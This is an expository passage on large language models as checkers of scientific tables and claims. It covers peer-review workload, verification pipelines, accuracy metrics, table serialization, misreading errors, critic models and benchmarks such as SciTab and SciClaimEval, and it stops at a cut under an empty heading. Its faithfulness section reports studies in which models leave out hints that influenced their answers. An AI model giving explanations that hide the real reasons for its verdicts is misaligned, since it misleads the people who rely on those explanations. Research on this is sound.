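# Large language models as checkers of tables and scientific results

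## What it means for a model to check a reported result

Scientific papers, financial reports and technical documents report results such as a score in a table, a sentence that ranks one method above another, or a derived formula. Checking a reported result means comparing it with what it is based on, usually a table or a calculation, and stating whether the two agree. Peer reviewers and copy editors have long done this by hand. Large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and write text in response to instructions, now do a growing share of it. A model with this task is a *checker* (*judge* in many studies), and its final answer, either a label such as "refuted" or a number on a scale, is its *verdict*.

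The growing number of submissions is the main reason for the change. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) reports that ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, received 1,013 submissions in 2018 and 19,619 in 2026. Submissions to the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence doubled in a year to more than 30,000, and the organizers recruited over 28,000 people to handle them. They also had a language model review all 22,977 papers that reached the full review stage. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that this took less than a day and cost under a dollar a paper. Simpler set-ups cost even less. The 23,652 model-written reviews used in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) cost 5.8 cents each.

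*Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) points out that human reviewers are mostly unpaid and early in their careers. In *Peer Review at Capacity* (2026), the journal editor Moreno thinks the problem is less a shortage of people than a system that keeps relying on the same few dependable reviewers. Either way, journals run out of reviewers, and *Manuscript rejected for lack of reviewers* (Turner, December 2026) reproduces a letter rejecting a paper without review because the journal lacked them.

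Models may also write better reviews than people do. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found that model reviews beat those of well-paid experts on every measure they could construct. But a good review can still include incorrect checks. Respondents to the survey by Biswas and colleagues rated the model's reviews well above human ones at identifying technical errors, but also thought them somewhat more likely to contain technical errors of their own.

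### One small table, four jobs

Take a paper that compares two methods on two datasets, where higher scores are better:

| | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Method A | 71.4 | 68.0 |
| Method B | 73.1 | 66.2 |

The claim "B beats A on both datasets" is false because B leads by 1.7 points on Dataset 1 but trails by 1.8 on Dataset 2. The claim "B is better on average" is also false, but by only 0.05 points, since A's mean is (71.4 + 68.0) / 2 = 69.70 and B's is (73.1 + 66.2) / 2 = 69.65. If both means are rounded to one decimal place, with halves going up, they appear tied at 69.7.

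The printed scores are presumably rounded, so a printed 73.1 can stand for anything from 73.05 to 73.15. B's unrounded mean therefore lies between 69.60 and 69.70 and A's between 69.65 and 69.75, and those ranges overlap. So although the printed table refutes the claim, the claim might hold for the unrounded results. The refutation also assumes that "average" means the plain mean of the two columns. If Dataset 1 had ten times as many test items as Dataset 2, an average weighted by size would put B ahead.

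Researchers ask models to do four rather different things with material like this.

In *claim checking*, the input is one claim and one table, usually with its caption, and the output is a label: supported, refuted or, in some datasets, not enough information. In *Table-Text Alignment*, Ho, Kumar and colleagues (2025) built on SciTab, a set of 1,224 such pairs from computer-science papers. For each claim they kept, they marked by hand the *evidence cells*, the smallest set of cells needed to determine the label. Two cells, 68.0 and 66.2, are enough to refute "B beats A on both", because a single loss makes the claim false. Supporting a claim of that form would take all four cells.

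In *copy checking*, the model checks a copy of a table against the original, rather than checking a claim, and usually gives the copy a score. The copy is typically one that software has extracted from a PDF. Horn and Keuper (2026), in *Beyond String Matching*, give the judge both versions, ask it to list up to five of the most significant errors, and then ask for a number from 0 to 10. Scoring is difficult because a conspicuous difference, such as a flattened two-level header, is often harmless, while a dropped decimal point is easy to miss and can turn 1.12 into 112. In the table above, a copy that swapped 68.0 and 66.2 would still contain all the right numbers, but it would make "B beats A on both" true.

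In *paper search*, the checker receives a whole document and must find what is wrong with it. The output is a list of alleged errors, each with a location and a description. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) assembled 83 published papers containing 91 errors that the original authors had acknowledged. The papers averaged almost 13,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and more than 17 images. The checker has to work out which parts to compare, such as a sentence in the abstract and a table several pages later. Sometimes the error is an omission, so there is no wrong sentence to find. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some of them by deleting text, such as the explanation of how the researchers had calculated their main measure.

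In the last job, *answer grading*, a model judges another model's answer to a question. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gave the practice its usual name, "LLM-as-a-judge", and described three formats, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still lists: the judge picks the better of two answers, scores one answer alone, or scores an answer against a reference solution. A reference solution can make grading much more accurate. In one test, GPT-4, a 2023 model, judged answers to ten mathematics questions twice each, with the order of the answers swapped. It accepted a wrong answer in 14 of the 20 trials with a plain prompt, in 6 when it reasoned step by step, and in 3 when it had the reference. It could solve at least some of the problems it misgraded.

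Tests of paper search also involve answer grading, because a person or model has to decide whether a response such as "the averages on page 7 look wrong" matches the error in the answer key. Often a model does this. Son and colleagues used GPT-4.1 for the matching, and Litvak used a model judge with some spot checks by hand. A published detection rate can therefore depend on both the model being tested and the model grading its responses.

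### From document to report

A *verification pipeline* is the chain of steps from a document to a verdict. Most pipelines include some version of six steps: turning the document into text, picking out the claims, finding the evidence for each, doing the calculations, reaching a verdict, and writing the report.

Converting a document can introduce errors, because a PDF records where marks sit on a page and software has to reconstruct which number belongs to which row. In *SciClaimEval*, Ho, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a small language model convert tables into JSON, a structured text format, and then inspected 100 of the results. Nineteen did not match the original table and another 22 had minor faults. In pilot runs by Son and colleagues, garbled equations led models to report formatting artifacts as mistakes in the paper, so the team added a correction pass and a manual audit. To guard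 against such errors, the AAAI system gave the model both the converted text and the PDF.

The next step is to identify the claims. A paper might state that "B beats A on both datasets and is better on average", which makes two claims, each needing its own verdict. To find candidate claims for *SciClaimEval*, Ho and colleagues searched for phrases such as "Table 1", split the surrounding paragraph into sentences and paired each sentence with the table it mentioned. They also kept the preceding sentences, since a claim about "this model" is unclear without them. The checker then matches each claim to its evidence by finding the right rows and columns, which in this example contain the scores of A and B on the two datasets.

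A pipeline can let the model calculate 69.70 and 69.65 in its own prose or pass the numbers to code. Code makes this a *deterministic check*, which gives the same answer every time for the same inputs, but the average will still be wrong if the code uses the wrong cells. Biswas and colleagues gave their model a Python interpreter for two of its five review stages, evaluations and correctness.

The verdict may be a label or a score, and the same score can mean different things from different models. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, six models rated the same 150 papers. One model's scores averaged 8.43, close to "accept", and another's averaged 3.95, a borderline reject.

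Many systems check the model's findings a second time before reporting them. In the checker that Bianchi and colleagues built to search published AI papers, one model call lists possible mistakes and another removes false alarms. Further calls sort the remaining items by type and propose a fix where a safe one exists. A person then receives a verdict with some *written reasoning*, the text that the model produced before or alongside the verdict.

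Few experiments test every step of checking a reported result. A claim-checking benchmark normally supplies the claim and a clean table, so the score doesn't measure whether the model would find the claim or extract the table correctly in a real paper.

### Counting right and wrong verdicts

The usual measures all come from four counts. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, compare two judges that looked for rule violations in 1,000 items, of which 83 really were violations. Here they are Judge X and Judge Y:

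| | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|
| Violations flagged (true positives, TP) | 63 | 47 |
| Harmless items flagged (false positives, FP) | 133 | 69 |
| Violations missed (false negatives, FN) | 20 | 36 |
| Harmless items left alone (true negatives, TN) | 784 | 848 |

*Precision* is the share of flags that are right, TP / (TP + FP). For Judge X, that is 63 / 196, or 32%. *Recall*, or sensitivity, is the share of real violations that the judge flags, TP / (TP + FN), here 63 / 83, or 76%. *Specificity* is the share of harmless items that it does not flag, TN / (TN + FP), here 784 / 917, or 85%. *F1* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), here 0.45.

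The F1 formula leaves out true negatives, so many studies also compute F1 with the harmless items as the target (0.91 for Judge X) and report the mean of the two scores, *macro-F1*, which is 0.68. Some papers use the same name for a different calculation, which averages precision and recall across classes and then computes F1 from those averages. *Macro F1 and Macro F1* (Opitz and Burst, 2019) shows that the two calculations can differ by as much as 0.5 and recommends the mean of the per-class F1 scores.

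Judge Y has better precision (41%), specificity (92%) and macro-F1 (0.71) than Judge X, but much worse recall (57%). Which judge is preferable depends on how much of a burden false alarms are. Somebody has to read Judge X's 133 false flags, while Judge Y misses 16 more violations. To compare how often different models misbehave, Collot and colleagues favour the mean of recall and specificity, which is higher for Judge X.

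Plain accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, is the least informative number here. A judge that never flagged anything would score 92%, higher than both Judge X (85%) and Judge Y (90%).

It also matters which class counts as positive. For *Beyond Case Law* (2026), human raters went over a model judge's grading of answers to legal questions. Judge and humans both accepted 61.2% of the answers and both rejected 27.1%; the judge rejected 10.8% that the humans accepted, and accepted 0.9% that they rejected. Treat correct answers as the target and the judge's precision is 98.6%. Treat wrong answers as the target, which is the natural choice for an error checker, and precision falls to 71.5%, with recall at 97%. Agreement is 88.3% whichever way one counts. (Studies of agreement often add Cohen's kappa, which discounts matches due to chance, or use the measured error rates to correct a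 checker's totals.)

Balanced test sets remove the reward for never flagging an error, but when the only labels are "supported" and "refuted", a checker can still get about half the claims right by guessing. If it can settle a share *k* of the claims and guesses on the rest, its expected accuracy is *k* + (1 − *k*)/2. A checker that can settle only 60% of the claims would therefore score about 80%.

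*SciClaimEval*, by Ho and colleagues, pairs a claim with the original table or figure and with an altered version that no longer supports it. A checker gets credit only when it labels both correctly, which would happen a quarter of the time by guessing. On the test set, OpenAI's o4-mini had a macro-F1 of 79.1 and got 60.6% of the pairs. One small open model, a version of LLaVA, had a macro-F1 of 48.4, about what guessing would earn, but got only 1.8% of the pairs. That is far below the rate for guessing, so the model must have been giving both versions the same label almost every time.

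Fewer of these measures work for paper search. Specificity requires a count of correct items left alone, and nobody can say how many correct statements a paper contains. Precision is also hard to measure. Litvak could measure recall on the planted errors but not precision, because the host papers had uncatalogued flaws of their own. Son and colleagues report precision by assuming that their list of errors is complete, so a flag on a real but unlisted error counts as a false positive.

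### Faithful and grounded reasoning

These measures all concern the verdict, but the written reasoning can independently fail to be grounded or faithful. Reasoning is *grounded* if its statements are true of the table or paper, and *faithful* if it reports what produced the verdict.

A checker might correctly answer "refuted" to the earlier claim, "B beats A on both", and explain that B scores 66.2 on Dataset 2 against A's 68.0. This reasoning is grounded because it matches the table. But the checker may label nearly every claim containing the word "both" as refuted because of a pattern it learned from its training examples. In that case, it would still answer "refuted" if B's score on Dataset 2 were raised to 69.2, which would make the claim true. Its explanation would then be accurate about the table but would not give the real reason for its verdict.

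Suppose instead that the checker misreads 66.2 as 62.6, writes that 62.6 is below 68.0, and answers "refuted" for that reason. This reasoning is faithful but not grounded, because the table contains no 62.6. The verdict is right only because the actual value, 66.2, is also below 68.0. If the claim were that B trails by less than two points on Dataset 2, the same misreading would produce a wrong answer.

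*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the standard account of faithfulness, which it distinguishes from *plausibility*, or how convincing an explanation is to people. A plausible explanation is not necessarily grounded, because a confident misquotation can convince anyone who does not look at the table. A definition by Camburu, quoted in *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), comes closer to the distinction here because it separates describing how a model decided from giving a correct argument for the answer.

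Studies use the word "faithful" loosely, so it helps to check what each one measured. *C2-Faith* (2026) calls a chain of reasoning faithful if it logically supports its answer. In *Table-Text Alignment*, Ho and colleagues found that models often gave the right label but failed to pick the cells that human annotators had marked, and took this as a sign that the labels "do not stem from faithful reasoning". They may be right, but their test measures agreement with people, so a model could reach its verdict from other cells, report exactly how it did so, and still fail.

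Anyone with the table can check whether a model's reasoning is grounded in it, but they can't see whether the reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgment should play no part in measuring faithfulness, because people who could already see how the model worked would not need the explanation. Researchers therefore use indirect tests, each with its own assumptions, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes. For example, they change a cell or add a hint and see whether the verdict and the stated reasons change together. Experiments summarized in *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) found models omitting hints that had influenced their answers. Jacovi and Goldberg worried most about explanations that are convincing but unfaithful. Their example was a court judge who reads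 a model's stated reasons for predicting that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes them for the real ones.

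## How models misread tables

A checker's reasoning cannot be grounded if it takes its numbers from the wrong cells. People see a table as a grid, but a language model usually receives it as one long string of text. Turning the grid into that string is known as *serialization*. In CSV, which puts commas between cells, the earlier table of two methods becomes:

```
Method,Dataset 1,Dataset 2
Method A,71.4,68.0
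Method B,73.1,66.2
```

Markdown looks much the same, with vertical bars (pipes) instead of commas. JSON often stores each row as a record with its own labels:

```
{"Method": "Method A", "Dataset 1": 71.4, "Dataset 2": 68.0}
{"Method": "Method B", "Dataset 1": 73.1, "Dataset 2": 66.2}
```

In the CSV version, nothing next to 66.2 shows that it belongs to Dataset 2. The model has to match the third item on the last line with the third item on the first. That is easy here, but a results table in a paper may have twenty rows and ten columns, with nearly every column holding numbers between 0.6 and 0.8. If the model is off by one column, it picks a number that looks as plausible as the right one. JSON records repeat the column name beside every value, which makes them longer. *TABQAWORLD* (2026) reports that this helped models look up single values but hurt them on calculations that run through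 several rows in order.

Ma, Chithanar and colleagues (2026), in *Table Serialization Determines Which Relations Language Models Preserve*, tested the effect of position directly. They filled tables with 256 random values, in shapes from 64 rows by 4 columns to 4 rows by 64 columns. They wrote each table twice, once row by row with the headers at the top, and once column by column with each header beside its values. Three small models, of roughly 3 billion parameters, had to find the row with a given value in one column and return that row's value from another column. Accuracy was 42 to 54 percentage points higher with the row-by-row text on the tallest tables, and 35 to 59 points higher with the column-by-column text on the widest.

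Most of the wrong answers were real values from elsewhere in the table. When one model read the widest tables row by row, it picked a value from the correct row 69% of the time but from the correct column only 4% of the time. When it read the tallest tables column by column, it got the column right 77% of the time and the row 7%. The models usually found the right row or column when its cells were next to each other in the text, but rarely when they were spread out.

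Some formats also drop part of the table's structure. Kim, Kang and Jung (2026), in *LTEM*, point out that CSV and standard Markdown cannot mark a cell that spans several columns. If a paper lists Dataset 1 and Dataset 2 under "Accuracy" and again under "F1", a careless conversion produces two columns called "Dataset 1". HTML and LaTeX can express the grouping, but they need more markup.

Table format seems to matter less for larger models. Kim and colleagues averaged the results of five, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found exact-match accuracy between 80.8% and 81.3% in every format except LaTeX (77.7%). However, their test kept only questions that two small models had answered correctly, which probably removed many of the cases where format would matter. *TABVERSE* (Ahsan, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) used harder questions and still found little difference. GPT-5.2 scored between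 57.3% and 58.0% on the same tables in HTML, LaTeX and Markdown, and Gemini 3 Flash scored between 65.0% and 65.7%.

### Wrong citations and missing rows

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly*, counted how often nine models misread tables supplied as clean text. They call these misreadings *data referencing errors* and divide them into two kinds.

An *incorrect citation* is a value that does not match the table because the model copied it wrongly, took it from the wrong row or column, or made it up. One table listed an actress's prizes in columns for year, organization and award. When asked for the next award after 2008, the model gave the organization, "Nikkan Sports Grand Prix (Fall)", instead of the award, "Best Supporting Actress".

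*Omitted information* means that the model leaves out rows or values needed to answer the question. One model, asked to count the festivals held in October, went through the table row by row but skipped the one on October 23.

The team used Claude Sonnet 3.7, a 2025 model from Anthropic, as a judge to find such errors automatically. Reasoning models write long responses, so the team split each one wherever the model began to reconsider, typically at the word "Wait", and had the judge examine one segment at a time. The judge compared every cited value with the table and every list of rows with the rows that should be in it. The team instructed it to ignore mistakes in arithmetic or logic.

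The judge also received the correct answer, because without it the judge tended to agree with the response. In one case, the table gave the Soviet Union 7 gold medals and 3 silver, with the 7 between asterisks. A model listing silver medals wrote 7 for the Soviet Union and concluded that it had won the most silver. Without the correct answer, the judge, Sonnet 3.7, agreed that the 7 was in the silver column, checked the other nine countries and reported no error. When given the correct answer (Sweden, with 4), it found that the Soviet figure should have been 3.

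A likely reason is that the response gives the judge a ready-made reading of the table, which is easier to continue from than the raw text. Yang and colleagues saw something similar in models checking their own work. Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, had to count first places in a table of 20 rows. It listed only 19 rows and counted 16 first places instead of 17. It recounted several times, even changing how it numbered the rows, but left out the same row each time. The correct answer helps a judge because it conflicts with the faulty reading, but a checker of new results does not normally have it.

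Three annotators with PhD-level training each reviewed 100 of the judge's decisions and on average considered 92.67% of them correct. That agreement is high enough to show that a rate of 30% or 40% is real, but rates near 5% are less certain, because wrongly flagging even a few percent of clean responses could account for much of a rate that low.

The table shows some of the results, in percent. WTQ contains questions about Wikipedia tables, and FinQA contains questions about financial reports. TableBench contains several kinds of questions, and the results here cover fact checking and numerical reasoning. SciTab is the set of claims from computer-science papers mentioned earlier.

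| Model and task | Correct answers | Responses with a misreading | Share of those still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, WTQ | 77.14 | 14.04 | 46.89 |
| Qwen3-8B, TableBench | 77.48 | 10.55 | 13.43 |
| Qwen3-8B, FinQA | 63.21 | 33.57 | 56.88 |
| Qwen3-8B, SciTab | 77.53 | 14.06 | 65.57 |
| gpt-oss-20b, WTQ | 78.38 | 5.71 | 38.31 |
| Llama4-Scout, WTQ | 55.71 | 46.48 | 30.66 |

Within the Qwen3 family, larger models misread tables less often. On WTQ, 35.5% of responses from the model with 1.7 billion parameters contained a misreading, compared with 16.2% for the 4 billion model and 14.0% for the 8 billion model. Table-R1-Zero-7B, a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained to answer table questions, answered 76.1% of WTQ questions correctly, compared with 43.3% for the original, but slightly more of its responses contained a misreading (19.3% compared with 17.6%).

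Telling the model to be careful made little difference. An added instruction not to "omit, miscite, or fabricate information" lowered Qwen3-8B's rate on WTQ from 14.04% to 12.50% and raised its accuracy by less than half a point. Switching the table format from JSON to Markdown barely changed the rate (14.34%), while CSV raised it to 17.54%.

### Right verdicts from misread tables

In the SciTab row, the most relevant to checking claims, Qwen3-8B misread the table in 14.06% of its responses, and 65.57% of those still ended in the right verdict. These make up 9.2% of all responses. Since the model was right 77.5% of the time, about 12% of its correct verdicts came with at least one misreading. Scoring only the verdict counts all of these as successes.

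One of these responses concerned a claim that a new family of metrics had the best score for every language pair. For Turkish–English, Qwen3-8B compared 0.763 for one of the new metrics with 0.704 for an older metric, BERTScore. The table has 0.714 for BERTScore, and 0.704 is its score in the next column, Chinese–English. The same passage gives 0.744 for another new metric where the table has 0.762, again using the figure from the next column. The comparison with BERTScore comes out the same with the correct numbers, and the response's conclusion was still right. Yang and colleagues mention only the BERTScore error.

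As with the misread 66.2 in the earlier example, a two-way verdict hides the error because it depends only on which of the two numbers is larger. The model would have had to read BERTScore's value as above 0.763 to reverse the comparison, and most neighbouring cells held lower values. Even a reversed comparison may not change the verdict if another language pair already refutes the claim, and a model with no useful evidence can still guess the right label.

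A misreading is usually more likely to make the answer wrong when the question asks for a specific value. On TableBench, only 13% of the responses with a misreading were correct, compared with 85% of the others. On SciTab, the figures were 66% and 79%. FinQA is an exception, because 57% of its responses with a misreading were correct even though many of the answers are numbers. A response counts as misread if it contains even one wrong value, so some of the errors may have been in figures that the final calculation didn't use.

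These gaps don't show how much harm misreading does, because a confusing table could cause both the misreading and a separate mistake in reasoning.

### Filtering, resampling and a small critic

A better test is to remove the misreadings and measure how much accuracy rises. Yang and colleagues did this in two ways, using Sonnet 3.7 as a *critic*, a model that inspects another model's output while it can still be changed.

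In the filtering experiment, a model answered each question eight times and the critic kept the responses with the fewest misreadings. Average accuracy rose from 77.6% to 79.7% for Qwen3-8B on WTQ, and from 55.2% to 65.9% for Distill-Qwen-7B, a weaker reasoning model, on TableBench. Filtering also improved majority voting, which selects the most common answer. On the WTQ questions where only some of Qwen3-8B's responses contained a misreading, voting accuracy rose from 70.8% with all eight responses to 73.5% with only those the critic kept.

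In the resampling experiment, the model rewrote a segment until the critic accepted it, with a limit of eight tries. The largest gain was 12.0 points, again for Distill-Qwen-7B on TableBench. Qwen3-8B gained 1.8 points on WTQ and only 0.4 on FinQA, although the judge had found misreadings in a third of its FinQA responses. The same model often produced a clean segment on another try, so these misreadings look more like lapses than a lack of ability.

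In both experiments the critic had the correct answer, and the team treats the results as an approximate upper limit. Some of the gain may come from the answer itself, because a critic that has it may check responses leading to a different answer more closely. Rejecting more of those responses would raise accuracy even if misreading did not cause their errors.

The team therefore trained a small critic, Critic-4B, that works without seeing the correct answer. They taught a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters to imitate 2,000 of Sonnet 3.7's judgments, then used reinforcement learning on 5,712 more examples. Training raised its F1 score for detecting misreadings from 69.5% to 78.2%. Half of the test segments contained an error, so a critic that flagged every segment would have scored 66.7%, only slightly below the untrained model. Sonnet 3.7 produced the labels with access to the correct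 answer, so the F1 score measures agreement with that model rather than with people.

If Critic-4B's precision and recall were both 78% on this balanced set, and errors occurred in 14% of segments instead of half, only about 37% of its flags would be right. That is tolerable for resampling, because a false alarm only leads to another try. With Critic-4B in place of Sonnet 3.7, the share of Distill-Qwen-7B's WTQ responses with a misreading fell from 46.0% to 30.6%, and its accuracy rose by 4.5 points. Qwen3-8B's share fell from 14.0% to 10.1%, and its accuracy rose by 1.1 points.

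### Newer and larger models

All nine models had at most 20 billion parameters by the paper's count, which for Llama4-Scout includes only the parameters active for each token. Much larger models also had some trouble in 2025. According to *MMTU* (2025), frontier models could find a fact planted in a long text almost perfectly, but their scores for finding a cell in a large table ranged from 45% to 92%.

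Models have since become nearly reliable at simply copying values from tables. In *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (Ritzert, 2026), six open-weight models extracted results from the tables of ten papers. Excluding one dataset with a units problem, the models' values differed by more than rounding in only 30 of 16,298 pairwise comparisons, or about 0.2%. Models can agree on a wrong number, but in a table that Ritzert checked by hand, every extracted value was correct. *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (2026) likewise found that a model could locate the right column among up to 60 others in CSV text and copy it almost without error.

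The models in the leaderboard study differed mainly in which rows they included. The table checked by hand had 26 results, and three of the six models left out the same nine, apparently because they treated those results as minor variants of other methods. A checker that did this could accept a claim that a method had the best score when a missing row had a better one.

Frontier models also give more correct final answers. *MERIT* (Jiang, Fan et al., 2026) reports WTQ scores of 89.0% for GPT-5.5, 87.6% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 82.9% for Claude Sonnet 5, all given the tables as images. Qwen3-8B, given the tables as text, scored 76.2%. Misreading therefore caused at most 11% of GPT-5.5's answers to be wrong. The study scored only final answers, so we don't know how many of the correct ones involved a misreading. These undetected misreadings may matter more on TabFact, a set of true-or-false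 claims about tables on which GPT-5.5 scored 93.7%, because a model can more easily misread a table there and still answer correctly.

*TableVista* (2026) examined a sample of 100 errors that two newer models, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-27B, made on table images. Of these, 54% came from misunderstanding the table, mostly by losing track of which row or column a value belonged to. Another 29% were mistakes in reasoning or calculation, and 12% were failures to see the image properly. In one example, GPT-5.4 had to pick the group with the lower value, where men had 15.2 and women had 11.8. It chose women when given a clean image, but in a simulated photograph it read 11.8 as 15.8, chose men, and returned a real value from the wrong row. Its written reasoning was consistent, so a reader without the table would have had no reason to doubt the answer.

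A row's position in the table also affects whether models notice its errors. In *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) asked models to find every row with a faulty value that could affect the answer to a question, and moved those rows around without changing their contents. GPT-5 Mini found all of them in 43.9% of cases when they were near the top and 60.6% when they were near the bottom. Qwen Plus and MiniMax-M2.5 each did about 12 points better with the rows near the bottom, and all three models missed more when the faulty rows were far apart. Letting the models inspect the table with code reduced the effect of position but did not remove it. Zhang and colleagues then had models search several shuffled copies of each table, merged the findings, and added instructions for dealing with the errors. This raised the accuracy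 of the final answers by 3.8 to 18.5 points across five models, but required extra model calls.

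## Checking a claim against a table

Besides finding the right cells, a checker has to work out what the claim asserts, do any calculation it needs and choose a label. *A Multi-Agent Approach for Claim Verification from Tabular Data Documents* (Saha, Lakshmanan and Ng, 2026) gives an example from a mining company's sustainability report. The claim is that reused or recycled water made up 55.82% of operational water use across all years. The table has one block of rows for all operations and another for mining operations, each with figures for seven years.

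Adding up the years for all operations gives 1,099,107 megalitres of reused water out of 1,968,929, or 55.82%, so the table supports the claim. The mining block has the same figures for reused water but lower ones for total use. A checker that used those figures would get about 75% and wrongly reject the claim. One that averaged the seven yearly percentages would get 55.76%, and its verdict would depend on how much error it allowed.

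### Test sets built from papers

Much of the research on such claims uses SciTab, a dataset that Lu, Pan and colleagues built from computer-science papers (*SCITAB*, 2023). They began with 872 sentences in which authors commented on their own tables. To get false claims, they had InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model, reverse the meaning of each sentence with as few edits as possible. They also had it write new claims about each table, many of which went beyond the data, to get claims that the table could not settle. Computer-science students then checked the results. The published set has 1,224 claims: 457 supported, 411 refuted and 356 labelled "not enough information".

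Lu and colleagues broke 100 of the claims into single steps and found an average of 4.76 steps per claim, with a maximum of 11. The most common steps were looking up a cell and comparing two numbers, but together these made up only 40% of all steps. One claim compares a productivity of 57.5% with random chance. To check it, a reader has to learn from the caption that "Prod." means productivity, know that chance here means 50%, find the cell and subtract.

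When false claims are written by editing true ones, a checker may be able to spot them from their wording without reading the evidence. In SciFact, an older set of claims about paper abstracts, Lu and colleagues found that 85 of 100 refuted claims simply added a negation such as "not". SciTab's refuted claims are more varied, and their most common fault is a wrong calculation result. Ho and colleagues instead altered the evidence in *SciClaimEval*, for example by changing a value or swapping the names of two rows, so the wording of a claim is the same whether it is true or false.

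### SciAtomic's chain of small steps

*Atomic Reasoning for Scientific Table Claim Verification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) covers fields beyond computer science. Its test set, SciAtomic, has 800 claims from machine learning, 762 from finance, 682 from medicine and 324 from materials science, all either supported or refuted. GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, wrote the claims, with instructions to make each one depend on at least five unstated steps and to avoid vague words such as "significantly". People then reviewed the claims.

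The team also designed a fixed chain of steps for checking them. Take the earlier table, where Method A scored 71.4 and 68.0 on the two datasets and Method B scored 73.1 and 66.2. For the claim "B beats A on both datasets", the chain would run as follows:

1. *Interpretation*: higher scores are better, and the claim requires B to win twice.
2. *Planning*: compare the methods on Dataset 1, then on Dataset 2.
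3. *Cell grounding*: for Dataset 1, find B's 73.1 and A's 71.4.
4. *Reasoning*: 73.1 is higher than 71.4.
5. *Recap*: B wins on Dataset 1. Steps 3 to 5 then repeat for Dataset 2, where 66.2 is lower than 68.0 and B loses.
6. *Conclusion*: B won only once, so the table refutes the claim.

The reasoning step uses a small set of reusable "atomic" skills covering the meaning of terms, the structure of the table, calculation, and trends or causes. In the team's example, the claim is that one language model beats another on perplexity, accuracy and word error rate. The interpretation step establishes that lower is better for perplexity and word error rate. The grounding step finds a value by counting down the rows and across the columns. Someone checking the reasoning chain can therefore see which step went wrong, although even a clear chain could differ from how the model reached its answer.

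Zhang and colleagues trained several small models on 350 of these chains, all from machine learning. A 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 improved from 63% to 81% on machine-learning claims and from 63% to 86% on finance, a field it had not trained on. On SciTab it hardly improved (58.5% to 59.2%).

The paper's claim to have outperformed GPT-4o is weaker than it sounds. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o equalled the small model on finance and beat it in the other three fields, though it may have been helped by having written the claims itself. The small models beat GPT-4o on SciTab only because Zhang and colleagues measured it at 55%, barely better than guessing between two labels. Two other teams, whose results appear below, measured it at 69 with three labels and 88 on a cleaned-up subset with two.

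### How far the scores have moved

When SciTab appeared, most models did little better than guessing. GPT-4 did best, with a macro-F1 of 64.8 across all three labels, while a trained student scored 84.7 on a sample of 60 claims. GPT-4 tended to be overconfident, labelling claims "supported" or "refuted" when the table didn't contain enough information to decide. InstructGPT made the opposite mistake and often answered "not enough information" when the table was sufficient.

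In *Analyzing LLM Instruction Optimization for Tabular Fact Verification*, Du, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested later models on 429 of the claims. The table compares their results with those of Saha and colleagues, who used the full set.

| Checker | Macro-F1 on SciTab, three labels |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, answering directly (Lu and colleagues) | 64.8 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning step by step (Du and colleagues) | 66.4 |
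| GPT-4o, reasoning step by step (Du and colleagues) | 69.1 |
| Qwen with 235 billion parameters, reasoning step by step (Saha and colleagues) | 73 |
| One trained student, 60 claims (Lu and colleagues) | 84.7 |

The best of these models closes about two-fifths of the gap between GPT-4 and the student. Written reasoning made no difference to GPT-4 in 2023, but it raised Qwen3-32B from 49.6 to 66.4.

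More elaborate set-ups have helped less. Saha and colleagues split the work among a planner, an executor that follows the plan and a verifier that checks the result. Their largest model did slightly worse this way (71) than on its own (73). Llama 8B, a much smaller model, improved from 53 to 65 when a separate 20-billion-parameter model served as its verifier, but fell to 45 when it verified its own work. The gain therefore probably came mostly from the stronger verifier rather than from dividing the work.

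Rewording the instructions can change which mistakes a checker makes without making it much more accurate. Du and colleagues used software to search for better instructions and tested them on TabFact, the set of claims about Wikipedia tables. When Qwen3-32B answered directly, the new wording raised the share of false claims it refuted from 38% to about 67%, but lowered the share of true claims it accepted from 90% to 67%. Overall accuracy rose by only 3.5 points.

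The newest scores are for *SciClaimEval*, which includes figures as well as tables. *SciTrue* (Bao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on the *SciClaimEval* development set, one item at a time. Claude Fable 5 had a macro-F1 of 86.3 and labelled both versions correctly in 74.4% of pairs. GPT-5.5 scored 84.5 and 69.9%. The best model in the original study, o4-mini, had scored 82.9 and 68.2% on the same items, so the improvement is modest. The best models now score close to the human average of 87.9, which Ho and colleagues measured on 45 of the table items.

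Some reported figures are much higher. In a public competition on the test set, a system by Bao and colleagues got both claims in a pair right about 98% of the time. The system relied on how the data was built. It matched the two claims in each pair by their wording and labelled the better-supported one "supported".

Suppose a model gives the original table a support score of 0.8 and the altered one 0.6. With a threshold of 0.5, the model wrongly accepts the altered table as well as the original. Comparing the two scores and accepting only the higher-scoring table gets both labels right. On the development set, this comparison raised the share of correct pairs for a combination of models from 72.2% to 93.5%, a larger gain than any change of model produced. The competition allowed it, but someone checking a real paper has only one version of each table, so 74% is the better guide for that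 job.

### Claims that a table cannot settle

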